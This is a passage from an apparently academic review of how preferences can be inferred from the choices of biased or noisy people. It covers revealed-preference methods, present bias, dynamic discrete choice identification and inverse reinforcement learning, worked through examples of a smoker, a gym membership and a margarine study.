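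She then chooses between two arrangements for dessert. Under one, she gets blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. The other is the reverse. Suppose she picks blueberries on tails. If b and h are the values that she puts on blueberries and huckleberries, her choice implies that

(2q − 1)(b − h) > 0

This inequality holds if the woman thinks tails is more likely than heads and prefers blueberries, or if she thinks tails is less likely and prefers huckleberries. This is a small version of the problem with (p, R) and (−p, −R). But the bet for money has already shown that q is above 0.55, so she must prefer blueberries. An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair would set q to one half, making the left side zero, and would learn nothing about her taste in berries.

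The argument assumes that the woman wants money, and that a dollar is worth as much to her after tails as after heads. It also assumes that the false belief behind her bet affects her choice of dessert. It therefore relies on a known reward in one task and on the same planner in both. Shah and colleagues use similar assumptions to train neural networks. The exclusion restrictions that economists favour require less knowledge of the reward, because they assume only that some variable changes a person's future prospects without changing their present utility.

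Knowing the reward lets an observer rule out any planner that could not have produced the observed behaviour from that reward. But somebody has to know the reward, which is difficult even with money. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of an investor who already owns shares. If the market falls she will be poorer, so an extra dollar will be worth more to her. If it would be worth one and a half times as much after a fall as after a rise, she should bet on a fall at even stakes whenever she thinks its probability is above 40 percent. An observer who assumed that a dollar was always worth the same to her would conclude that she expected a fall, when she might only want insurance.

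Assuming the same planner across tasks stops the observer from inventing a new bias for every occasion, but the observer must then decide which tasks are similar enough for the assumption to hold. Anchoring, for example, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose that seeing a high number raises someone's offers by 40 percent for chocolate but only 10 percent for wine, and that after seeing one they offer $22 for a bottle of wine. An observer who had measured the bias on chocolate would divide by 1.4 and conclude that the wine was worth about $15.70 to them, instead of dividing by 1.1 to get the correct value of $20.

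Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a determined opponent could explain the coin bets without assuming the woman made any mistake. She might simply like betting on tails after a run of heads. They reject this explanation because the preference would be odd and would not help an economist predict what she will do elsewhere, whereas the gambler's fallacy also explains her choice of dessert. This seems right for coins, but it is a judgement about which explanation is more sensible and useful, since the bets fit both.

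### Choosing from a short list of biases

The same method can detect a person's mistaken beliefs about her future behaviour. She attaches a small payment to either exercising or watching television, and receives the money only if she later chooses that option. Suppose she always attaches the payment to exercise but then watches television, and beforehand would prefer to have exercise as her only option. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she has a self-control problem and underestimates it.

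A learner can be limited to explaining mistakes with a list of biases that psychologists and economists have already described. This makes the search much easier because it excludes every decomposition that needs a bias nobody has thought of. However, the learner then has to explain an unlisted mistake as a listed bias, as noise, or as a preference. Even when the list contains the right bias, behaviour may not be enough to identify it.

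Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this problem with a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit herself to doing so if she could. During labour she changes her mind and asks for them. She may have a self-control problem, in which case the best policy is to hold her to her plan. Or she may have *projection bias*, which means underestimating how much her preferences will change when her circumstances do. In that case she did not appreciate how painful labour would be, and the best policy is to give her the anaesthetics. An analyst whose list of possible biases included only one of these would confidently recommend the policy that suits it, even if the woman had the other.

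There is experimental evidence of projection bias. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which long-time heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated when they named their price offered significantly less than those who were going without, even though both groups were choosing for the same future situation and had plenty of experience of craving.

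More observations can sometimes separate the two explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that projection bias makes a person's predictions depend on how they feel at the time, so a hungry person bets that they will order a large meal next week and a full person bets that they will order a small one. They can't think of a self-control problem that would have this effect. If the pregnant woman were more inclined to plan for anaesthetics on a day when she had toothache, that would suggest projection bias.

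The bets become harder to interpret when behaviour is unpredictable. Suppose the woman with the television exercises one time in four. Betting that she will exercise loses money on average, but it also gives her an extra reason to exercise, which she may consider worth the cost. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have not found a way to measure beliefs in this situation.

The smoker presents a more basic difficulty. If they bet every night on quitting tomorrow and lose every time, we can infer that they predict their own behaviour badly, but not whether the wish to quit or the wish to smoke is the better guide to their welfare.

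### Keeping only the choices that do not conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid this question by working with choices rather than underlying preferences. They describe each decision by the set of available options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d. An ancillary condition is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf would ignore, such as the time of the decision, a default setting, or a number the person has just seen. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

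Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing with tomorrow's coffee, and chooses either at the time or the evening before.

| Options available | Choice made over coffee | Choice made the evening before |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette, gum, nothing | Cigarette | Gum |
| Cigarette, gum | Cigarette | Gum |
| Cigarette, nothing | Cigarette | Nothing |
| Gum, nothing | Gum | Gum |

The smoker never chooses "nothing" when gum is available, so gum is unambiguously better than nothing. Every comparison that involves a cigarette depends on when the smoker chooses, so P* does not rank the cigarette. A machine that followed P* would offer gum rather than nothing, but would have no basis for deciding whether to offer a cigarette.

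The method has several advantages. Bernheim and Rangel prove under weak assumptions that P* never forms a cycle, such as ranking x above y, y above z, and z above x. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what the person chose. The method also works for anchoring. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. He concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to this person, without choosing a value within that range.

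Leaving the question open is less satisfactory for a machine that has to decide whether to hand over the cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made under some conditions, which they call *pruning*. Excluding the choices made over coffee ranks the cigarette last, and excluding those made the evening before ranks it first. They note that some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, while others would trust the later one because only then does the person properly appreciate the reward. They say that choices alone cannot settle this disagreement.

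Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition takes judgement too. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of the situation would stay the same if someone else made the decision. Chocolate tastes the same whoever picks it, so its taste is part of the option. A number the chooser has just seen affects only how they choose, so it is an ancillary condition. For the rude vendor, the answer may depend on whether the person still has to collect the chocolates from him. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line differently, and claim only that their framework shows where they disagree.

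Mistakes that a person makes under every observed condition are a bigger problem, because they create no conflict between choices, so P* can't detect them. In an example from Bernheim's later article, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red box of apples because she remembers seeing bananas in the yellow one, which actually contains pears. If the observer only sees her choose between closed boxes, and she never remembers correctly, the yellow box is unambiguously chosen over the red one. Bernheim would exclude these choices, because Norma misunderstands what her options lead to.

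He limits mistakes to misunderstandings of this kind, and says that economic research has never shown people to be wrong about which outcomes they value for their own sake. This limit avoids a circular definition in which mistakes are choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences are whatever a person's unmistaken choices reveal. But it is still a strong normative assumption. By this definition, a smoker who fully understands what cigarettes do and lights one anyway has made no mistake, even if they firmly chose gum the evening before.

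Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they probably weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises the related practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have wanted if they had reasoned correctly. If these critics are right, some questions about what the smoker really wants have no answer, and always inferring a single reward function overstates what can be known.

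### Asking people which choices were mistakes

An observer could also ask the smoker which of their choices they consider mistakes. This excludes decompositions that contradict people's own view, and the observer does not need to know the mistakes in advance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested a version of this with lotteries. They paid people in a way that encouraged them to report honestly which axioms, or rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were correlated with response times and measures of cognition,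 which gives some support to calling them mistakes. But people may revise an inconsistent choice partly because someone pointed it out. Consistent choices can also be bad for the person making them, as a smoker's can be even when they satisfy every axiom.

Self-assessment also depends on who is judging and how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research showing that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A learner that accepted every self-assessment would include these errors in its account of what people want. For example, someone unaware of their own racial bias may sincerely describe a biased decision as fair.

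Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested treating what people do and what they approve of as two sources of evidence with different biases. Economists call these revealed and stated preferences. For example, people discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they want. Martin argued that if the same beliefs and preferences lie behind both actions and statements, any difference between the two must come from bias.

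A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let u be the true value of a cigarette to the smoker, compared with not having one. Suppose that bias adds b to this value when the smoker acts, and c when the smoker is asked for approval. The observer can then measure

value shown by action = u + b

value shown by approval = u + c

Subtracting one from the other gives b − c, so the true value u cancels out. Say the smoker acts as though a cigarette is worth 3 but approves of smoking as though it is worth −2. Because these differ by 5, at least one of them must be biased. The approval may be accurate, in which case u is −2 and temptation adds 5, or the action may be accurate, in which case u is 3 and the smoker is understating their approval to please the doctor. If the same bias affected both equally, the difference would be zero and the observer would not detect it.

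To get any further, the observer has to assume something about the biases, for example that people's approval is less biased than their actions. Martin thought this was typically true, but the pregnant woman with projection bias is an exception, because she approved of the plan before she knew what labour was like. He accepted that a learner would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, and hoped that comparing approval with actions would reduce how much it needed. How much the comparison would help depends on how often the two differ, which he suggested measuring first.

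### Learning what counts as a mistake from text

People have written a lot about preferences and mistakes, in psychology papers, encyclopedia articles and novels. In his post, Armstrong considers whether a learner could use this text after seeing only a few labelled examples, such as a description of the anchoring experiment with the label "bias".

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, the labelled examples give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can start reading the rest of the text as people intended. It can then learn finer distinctions from that text and work out which statements are lies, metaphors or exaggerations. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He mentions that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and suspects that individual biases and preferences similarly share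 a lot of machinery. The learner might sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors everywhere else. It would treat a psychology paper as one more piece of human behaviour to predict, without learning from it which behaviour is mistaken. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because the examples would not contain enough information to identify the right categories.

Large language models are an obvious candidate for the learner in the optimistic scenario, since they train on text of this kind. But a model that labels anchoring a bias may only be repeating textbook accounts of a famous experiment. Unfamiliar cases would be a better test, particularly cases like the rude vendor, where a small change in the story could change people's verdict. Even perfect agreement with human judges would show only that the model had learned their assumptions, including any blind spots they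 share. When Americans and Indians judge the same behaviour differently, somebody still has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

Programmers may make such decisions without noticing. Armstrong remarks that they could introduce the labels implicitly as they correct what look like obvious errors. If a team keeps adjusting a learner until it infers that the smoker wants to quit, the team has itself supplied the normative assumption.

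## Checking whether present bias can be told from preference

Suppose an observer has decided that present bias is a mistake and wants to measure it in one person. The person repeatedly makes two choices. In choice 1, they can have a small reward now or a large one next period. In choice 2, they can have the small reward next period or the large one the period after. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

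Give the small reward a utility of 1 and the large one a utility of v. The person is noisily rational with precision α and discounts quasi-hyperbolically, so β marks down everything later than now and δ is the ordinary discount factor per period. The log-odds of taking the small reward are

choice 1: α(1 − βδv)

choice 2: αβδ(1 − δv)

With α = 4, β = 0.6, δ = 0.95 and v = 1.5, these come to 0.58 and −0.97. The person looks like a textbook case of present bias, taking the small reward 64 percent of the time when it is available now but only 28 percent of the time when both rewards lie in the future.

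However, even if δ is known, the observer has only two percentages from which to infer three unknowns, α, β and v. Many combinations of these therefore fit equally well. A model with no present bias also fits equally well if the small reward is worth more to the person today than tomorrow. In the table, δ is 0.95 throughout, and the values of β and v are rounded.

| | α | β | Large reward | Small reward | Takes small in choice 1 | Takes small in choice 2 |
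|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person | 4 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| Stronger bias, more noise | 3 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| Weaker bias, less noise | 8 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| No bias | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.57 today, 1.17 tomorrow | 64% | 28% |

These people want different things. The second person would give up one and a half small rewards for a large one, but the third would not.

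The observer could add a third choice, between the small reward now and the large reward now. Both rewards are immediate, so the choice depends on α and v but not on β. The three present-biased people take the large reward 92, 88 and 85 percent of the time, in order of rising α. These rates distinguish them in principle, but the observer needs nearly 600 such choices before the gap between 88 and 85 percent is twice its standard error.

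The unbiased person is harder to rule out. If the large reward is worth 1.5 to them today, as it is on later days, they take it only 43 percent of the time, and the observer can rule them out. But if the large reward may be worth more to them today, a value of 2.07 makes them take it 88 percent of the time, exactly as the original person does. The observer can never tell the two apart by repeating these three choices.

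### Dynamic discrete choice

Econometricians have studied the general version of this problem for decades under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. A person in some observed state picks one of a few actions, taking later utility into account. The person then receives some utility and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. Rawat and Rust show that this is very nearly the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning. Economists call the policy "conditional choice probabilities".

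The main difference is in how the two fields explain randomness. The economists' unseen extra payoffs give the same formula as noisy rationality, but they change what the future is worth. Someone who will see those payoffs before choosing can take whichever option turns out better on the day. If Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, the expected value of reaching s is

V(s) = (1/α) ln Σ_a exp(α Q(s,a))

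With α = 1 and two options each worth zero, V is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the value of having a choice.

Some IRL methods leave this part out. According to Rawat and Rust, the first Bayesian version, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, treats random choices as errors and values the future as if the person will always pick the best action. The *maximum causal entropy* method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, includes this part. They started from a different idea than the economists, looking for the most random policy that still matches the average features of the observed behaviour, but arrived at almost the same equations. Theorems about what can be learned from data in dynamic discrete choice therefore also apply to this kind of IRL.

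### Every discount function has a utility function that fits

With five states and two actions, the policy contains five free numbers, one probability per state, while the reward function contains ten. Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, often setting it to zero. That leaves five unknown rewards and five probabilities, so the observer can solve for the rewards only by choosing a discount factor first, with no information left to estimate it.

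Rust (1994) proved that choices alone do not determine the parts of such a model, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out how much information is missing. If a person discounts exponentially, an observer can pick any discount factor and find a utility function that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

An example in Rawat and Rust's survey shows this. It sets the utility of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For someone who smokes on 95 mornings out of 100, smoking has utility ln 0.95, about −0.05, and abstaining has utility ln 0.05, about −3. With α = 1, the value of facing this choice is ln(0.95 + 0.05), which is zero. If utilities are set this way in every state, every state is worth zero, so how the smoker discounts the future makes no difference. This utility function therefore fits their behaviour for every value of β and δ. It closely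 resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy decomposition, in which the smoker wants to do exactly what they do.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the result to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters. Measure utility in units of the noise, so that α drops out, and give a reference action, 0, a utility of zero in every state. The log-odds of choosing action a in state x are then

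ln [P(a|x) / P(0|x)] = u(x,a) + βδ F(x,a)

Here u(x,a) is the utility the person gets now, and F(x,a) is the difference choosing a instead of 0 makes to their future prospects. The data determine the left side, but the observer must decide how to divide it between the two terms on the right.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, for any β and δ, exactly one utility function reproduces the choices. The proof works backwards from the last period, where the log-odds are the utilities because there is no future to consider. In the period before, the observer uses the chosen β and δ to calculate the future's value, subtracts it from the log-odds, and treats the remainder as utility. Repeating this step back to the first period gives the whole utility function. The theorem also holds with an infinite horizon.

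The unbiased person in the table is an example. If the observer keeps α = 4, δ = 0.95 and v = 1.5 but assumes β = 0.9, the small reward must be worth 1.43 today and 1.14 tomorrow. Every other value of β has its own pair of worths for the small reward.

Rawat and Rust warn that if the utility assumed for the reference action is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For the smoker, the assumption would be that abstaining is worth the same with the morning coffee as in the doctor's waiting room.

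### Exclusion restrictions

An *exclusion restriction* supplies some of the missing information by using a variable that affects a person's future prospects but not their present utility. Suppose the government announces that cigarettes will cost twice as much from next month. Today's cigarettes cost and taste the same as before, but being addicted next month will cost more. If a smoker responds by cutting down today, they must care about next month, and the size of the cut shows how much they care.

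In the equation for the log-odds, this amounts to finding two states, x₁ and x₂, in which u(x,a) is the same. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the utility:

difference in log-odds = βδ [F(x₁,a) − F(x₂,a)]

Utility also cancels when an observer subtracts what a smoker approves of from what the smoker does, but that leaves only the difference between two unknown biases. Here, cancelling utility leaves β, δ and quantities the observer can calculate from the data.

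Somebody still has to judge that the two utilities are equal. If news of the price rise makes the smoker anxious, and anxiety makes them want a cigarette, the restriction is false and the estimate of β will be wrong.

Identifying two unknown discount factors, β and δ, requires at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues show that each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ, which describes a curve. Each point where two of these curves cross is a candidate pair of values. Unless the curves share a whole section, restrictions in periods t_a and t_b of a T-period problem give at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) crossings. For ten periods with restrictions in the first and second, the maximum is 9 × 8 = 72. With an infinite horizon and J states, it is J². If no crossing has sensible values, the data are inconsistent with the model.

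The two-reward example shows this on a small scale. We keep α = 4, δ = 0.95 and v = 1.5, and assume that the small reward is worth the same today and tomorrow. This is an exclusion restriction because it equates utility across two periods. Before this assumption, every β fitted with some pair of values for the small reward. Setting the two values equal gives a quadratic equation with two solutions: β is 0.6 and the small reward is worth 1, or β is about 0.3 and the small reward is worth 0.57. The immediate choice then distinguishes them, because a person with the higher β takes the large reward 88 percent of the time and a person with the lower β takes it 98 percent of the time.

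Real data can supply many restrictions. Abbring and colleagues apply their method to American households buying margarine. The price of a rival brand should not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys, but it may affect future purchases, because prices persist from week to week and buying a brand makes the household loyal to it. With four brands, they find 3,400 usable pairs of states. An earlier analysis of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, put the discount factor at 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward four weeks away keeps less than 3 percent of its value. It is hard to believe that people discount next month so steeply, and the estimate may instead reflect a short planning horizon. Daljord died in June 2020. His co-authors posted the manuscript in 2025 without its estimates of present bias, because they could no longer access the data and nobody had cleared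 the results for release.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the candidates to one. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, assumes that utility stays constant over time while the end of the decision problem comes closer. A worker near retirement, for example, may enjoy work as much as before but have fewer years left to benefit from what they do now. Changes in behaviour as the end approaches then identify β and δ uniquely, provided the agent is sophisticated, the observer knows enough pairs of states and actions with equal utility, and the data cover at least 3J − 1 periods, where J is the number of states (14 periods for five states). Assuming constant utility rules out an agent who values the small reward at 1.57 today and 1.17 tomorrow, but the assumption is false for anyone whose tastes change with age.

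Observing people who differ from one another can help too. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

### Why the data determine βδ better than β or δ

A proof of identification assumes unlimited data. With a realistic amount, the product βδ is much easier to estimate than either factor.

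Consider a problem with three periods. In period 2, only one later period remains, and the person multiplies its utility by βδ. Suppose some variable has no effect on utility in period 2 but raises the value of choosing a particular action by one unit in period 3, and it increases the log-odds of that action in period 2 by 0.4. Then βδ is 0.4, which could mean β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, or β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. No further restriction in period 2 can separate β from δ, because they appear there only as a product.

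The observer needs choices from period 1, when two later periods remain. In that period, the person multiplies the utility of period 2 by βδ and that of period 3 by βδ². Period 3 therefore gets a weight of 0.2 under the first pair of values and 0.32 under the second. But the observer has to infer this difference from choices that also depend on what the person expects to do in period 2. In Abbring and colleagues' equations for period 1, β and δ are interchangeable in every term except one, and that term is likely to vary closely with the others.

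They simulated a million people over three periods with β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. When they used the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. When they used simulated choices, which include sampling error, the estimates from 100 data sets were spread along the curve β = 0.40/δ. Each data set gave a fairly precise estimate of the product βδ, but not of β and δ separately. Bayesian methods for fitting hyperbolic agents have the same problem, since the data provide little information about which point on the curve is right and the answer therefore depends on the prior.

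They also fitted an exponential discounting model to these present-biased people. The estimate of δ was 0.40, the product of the true β and δ. An observer who never considered present bias would get a precise estimate and conclude that these people were simply very impatient, when their long-run discount factor was 0.50.

Tsubota's simulations show how much data the stronger assumptions require. He gave simulated people two options in each of 16 periods, with β = 0.85 and δ = 0.90. With 10,000 people, the estimates of β averaged 0.83 with a standard error of about 0.20. Two standard errors either side of this average run from 0.44 to 1.22, so even 160,000 choices could not reliably distinguish mild present bias from none. The test was also favourable, because its utility model had the correct form and the search for the utility parameters started within 5 percent of their true values.

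The utility parameters were estimated much more precisely, and one with a true value of 0.5 had a standard error of 0.012. An observer may therefore be able to learn which option a person enjoys more at the time from data that provide little information about their present bias. This depends on the assumptions that kept utility simple and constant, since by Theorem 1 a wrong utility function can otherwise compensate for a wrong β.

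### Reversals and commitment

Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions are a poor way to capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, because the restrictions detect reversals only indirectly. An analyst can assume β = 1, use one restriction to estimate δ, and check whether the resulting preferences satisfy the other restriction. If they don't, some choice has reversed, but the evidence is spread over a long chain of expected future choices.

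Even an apparent reversal does not prove present bias. Someone who chooses the shorter massage today but the longer one for next week may have a sore back today, which would give even an unbiased person an extra liking for a massage today. A better test is to ask the person about the same rewards on the same dates at two different times.

Suppose the person in the two-reward example makes choice 2 on Monday, between the small reward on Tuesday and the large one on Wednesday, and unexpectedly gets a chance to reconsider on Tuesday. The three present-biased people in the table choose the small reward 28 percent of the time on Monday and 64 percent on Tuesday. For the unbiased person, the small reward is worth 1.17 on Tuesday whichever day they decide, so they choose it 28 percent of the time on Monday and 27 percent on Tuesday. A few dozen such pairs of choices would usually be enough to tell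 a present-biased person from the unbiased one, and the observer would not need to know v or α first.

New information can also change a person's mind overnight, but if people's expectations are right on average, it should not keep pushing them towards the small reward. Projection bias is harder to rule out, because someone who always underestimates on Monday how hungry they will be on Tuesday would show the same pattern.

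A sophisticated agent may also give up some utility for *commitment*, which means removing options from their own future choices. Without noise, and with β = 0.6, the large reward on Wednesday is worth 0.6 × 0.95² × 1.5, or about 0.81, to the person on Monday, and the small one on Tuesday is worth 0.57. The person knows that on Tuesday they will take the small reward, because it will then be worth 1 and the large one only 0.6 × 0.95 × 1.5, or about 0.86. They would therefore give up as much as 0.24 units of utility on Monday to make the small reward unavailable. An unbiased person gains nothing from having fewer options, unless they dislike temptation for its own sake.

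We learn much less from a lack of demand for commitment. A naive person expects to be patient on Tuesday, so they see no reason to pay for commitment. Economists describe partly naive people with a third number, β̃, the β a person expects to have in the future. It equals β for a sophisticated agent and 1 for a fully naive one. In this example, the person foresees giving in only if β̃ is below about 0.70. Someone with a true β of 0.6 who believes it is 0.8 pays nothing on Monday and takes the small reward on Tuesday.

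Economists have long treated demand for commitment as evidence of sophisticated present bias. Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used this demand to identify the discount factors in a dynamic discrete choice model, and they suggested doing so as a more promising approach than their own.

### The mammography study and its proof

Partly naive people are the hardest case. Fang and Wang (2015) tried to estimate β, β̃ and δ together from women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. The scan suits the question because its drawbacks are immediate and any benefits come later. They relied on exclusion restrictions, and a family history of breast cancer might supply one if it doesn't also make the scan more frightening.

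They also claimed a general proof that enough exclusion restrictions identify all three numbers and the utilities for almost all data sets that the model can generate. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) show that the proof does not work, and list nine papers that cite the original study for its analysis of identification.

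The proof starts by counting equations and unknowns. The choice probabilities provide one equation for each unknown utility, and the three discounting parameters are extra unknowns. With four exclusion restrictions, the system has one more equation than unknowns. A theorem from mathematical economics implies that such a system has no solution for almost all data sets. Fang and Wang argued that the true values must nevertheless solve the system, because the data came from the model, and that they must therefore be the only solution.

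The last step is wrong, and Abbring and Daljord show this with a much simpler model. It has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three observed numbers, each equal to a₁ + a₂, so there are more equations than unknowns. Three numbers picked at random will almost never be equal, so the equations have no solution for almost all data sets. If the data do come from the model, the three numbers are equal. If each is 5, for example, there are infinitely many solutions, including 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 0 and 5.

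Fang and Wang's result covers "almost all data sets", but the exceptions include every data set that the model can produce, so it does not apply to the cases that matter. Abbring and Daljord call the result void rather than false, because it is a claim about an empty set. They add that Fang and Wang never check a condition that their borrowed theorem requires, but that checking it would not have fixed the argument.

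Fang and Wang's model may still be identified despite the refutation, and their conclusions about mammograms may still be right. In their later paper, Abbring and colleagues say their results support the identification of a model by Chan, who used similar reasoning to study self-control and welfare benefits. They say the same may be true of Fang and Wang's model. However, their method assumes sophisticated agents and does not readily extend to partly naive ones.

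Abbring and colleagues report one positive result for partly naive agents. In a study of demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2019) proved that the discounting parameters are uniquely identified in a model with three periods and a particular set of exclusion restrictions. Tsubota, by contrast, says that β̃ would not be identified in his setting, because it depends on what people expect themselves to do, and choice data do not record expectations. The coin bets and exercise bets that Kőszegi and Rabin propose would supply some information about those expectations.

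### When the learner already knows how the person discounts

Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a learner cannot, in general, work out what is best for a person, even if it knows the discount function in advance and so does not need to estimate β and δ.

Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

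Three kinds of agent deal with this conflict differently. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys a membership and exercises. A naive agent buys a membership, intending to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy one. An exponential discounter behaves the same way whichever kind it is, because its best plan never changes.

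Skalse and Abate define a noisily rational version of each agent and assume that the learner knows the agent's type, discount function and noise level, as well as the environment. They also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, since hyperbolic discounting can otherwise make the total discounted reward infinite. Under these assumptions, behaviour determines the reward function up to a version of potential shaping for both sophisticated and naive agents.

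For an exponential discounter, shaping is harmless if the machine plans with the same discount factor as the person. A machine meant to help a present-biased person usually should not discount as they do, and when it doesn't, shaping can change its advice. The following table illustrates this by changing the rewards in the gym example.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
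| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

With the alternative rewards, the person likes signing up and hates being in the gym, whatever they do there. Once they are inside, exercising is still worth one unit less than going home, at −46 + 15 = −31 against −30. At the start, buying and exercising is still worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1, and buying and going home is still worth −1. At any level of noise, a naive person behaves exactly the same under both sets of rewards, and so does a sophisticated one.

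Suppose a machine plans for this person with an ordinary exponential discount factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the machine should encourage it. Under the alternative rewards, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so the person should not join. Even with exact knowledge of how the person discounts, the learner therefore cannot determine whether they should join.

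Theorem 9 extends this result beyond the gym to every environment of this kind in which the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. Suppose the machine plans with an exponential discount factor γ. Unless γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, relative to one now, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, that weight is 0.57. The theorem would therefore apply to a machine that removed the present bias and planned with 0.95. It would not apply to a machine that planned with 0.57, but that machine would treat the person as far more impatient in the long run than they are.

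Even with a machine that matches the first step, the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment if the person's discounting is not exponential over all the delays that could occur (Theorem 8).

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient to capture the preferences of such people. The word "alone" matters because their theorems allow any reward function, and show that a rival exists without showing that anyone would find it plausible. The theorems also apply to a perfectly consistent person whose exponential discount factor differs from the machine's. The problem therefore arises when the machine plans with a different discount function from the person's, and present bias matters because it gives the machine a good reason to use a different one.

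Further assumptions about the rewards can rule out alternatives. An observer who knew that going home is worth zero, from both the gym and the street, could reject the alternative in the table. Others would remain, because the value of getting fit and the unpleasantness of exercise can change together without changing behaviour. To rule them all out, the observer would have to know the reward for one action in every state, including the reward for getting fit, which is much of what they wanted to find out.

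## Checking whether noise, short planning and false beliefs can be told from preference

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the learner knew exactly how noisy the person's choices were. Usually the noise level is unknown, and a learner cannot infer it from choices alone.

### Noise and the scale of rewards

The smoker who lights up on 95 mornings out of 100 has log-odds of smoking of about 2.9. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds equal α times the difference in value between smoking and abstaining, so this behaviour fits α = 1 and a difference of 2.9. It also fits α = 0.1 and a difference of 29, which would describe someone who cares a great deal about cigarettes and chooses carelessly, or α = 10 and a difference of 0.29, which would describe someone who cares very little and chooses carefully.

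Longer tasks do not help separate noise from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q(s,a) by ten, and dividing the noise parameter α by ten then restores every choice probability. Behaviour therefore reveals only the product of α and the rewards, so a noise level cannot be interpreted until the scale of the rewards is fixed.

This is often harmless, because the ratios between rewards don't depend on α. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes this point about the value of travel time. If each extra minute lowers the log-odds of taking a route by 0.2 and each extra dollar lowers them by 0.5, the traveller would pay 40 cents to save a minute, or $24 an hour, whatever α is. This holds only if nothing missing from the model varies with time or cost. For example, if slower roads are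 prettier and the model leaves out scenery, travellers will seem to mind delay less than they do.

Scale matters when an observer compares tasks. Say the smoker's log-odds of smoking are 2 when rested and 1 when tired. Tiredness could have halved α, or it could have halved the value of a cigarette to the smoker. A task with a known reward can fix the scale. Someone who chooses the better-paid of two options 73 percent of the time when it pays $1 more has an α of 1 per dollar. Log-odds of 2.9 for smoking would then mean that smoking is worth $2.90 more to them than abstaining, provided they choose as carefully about cigarettes as about money.

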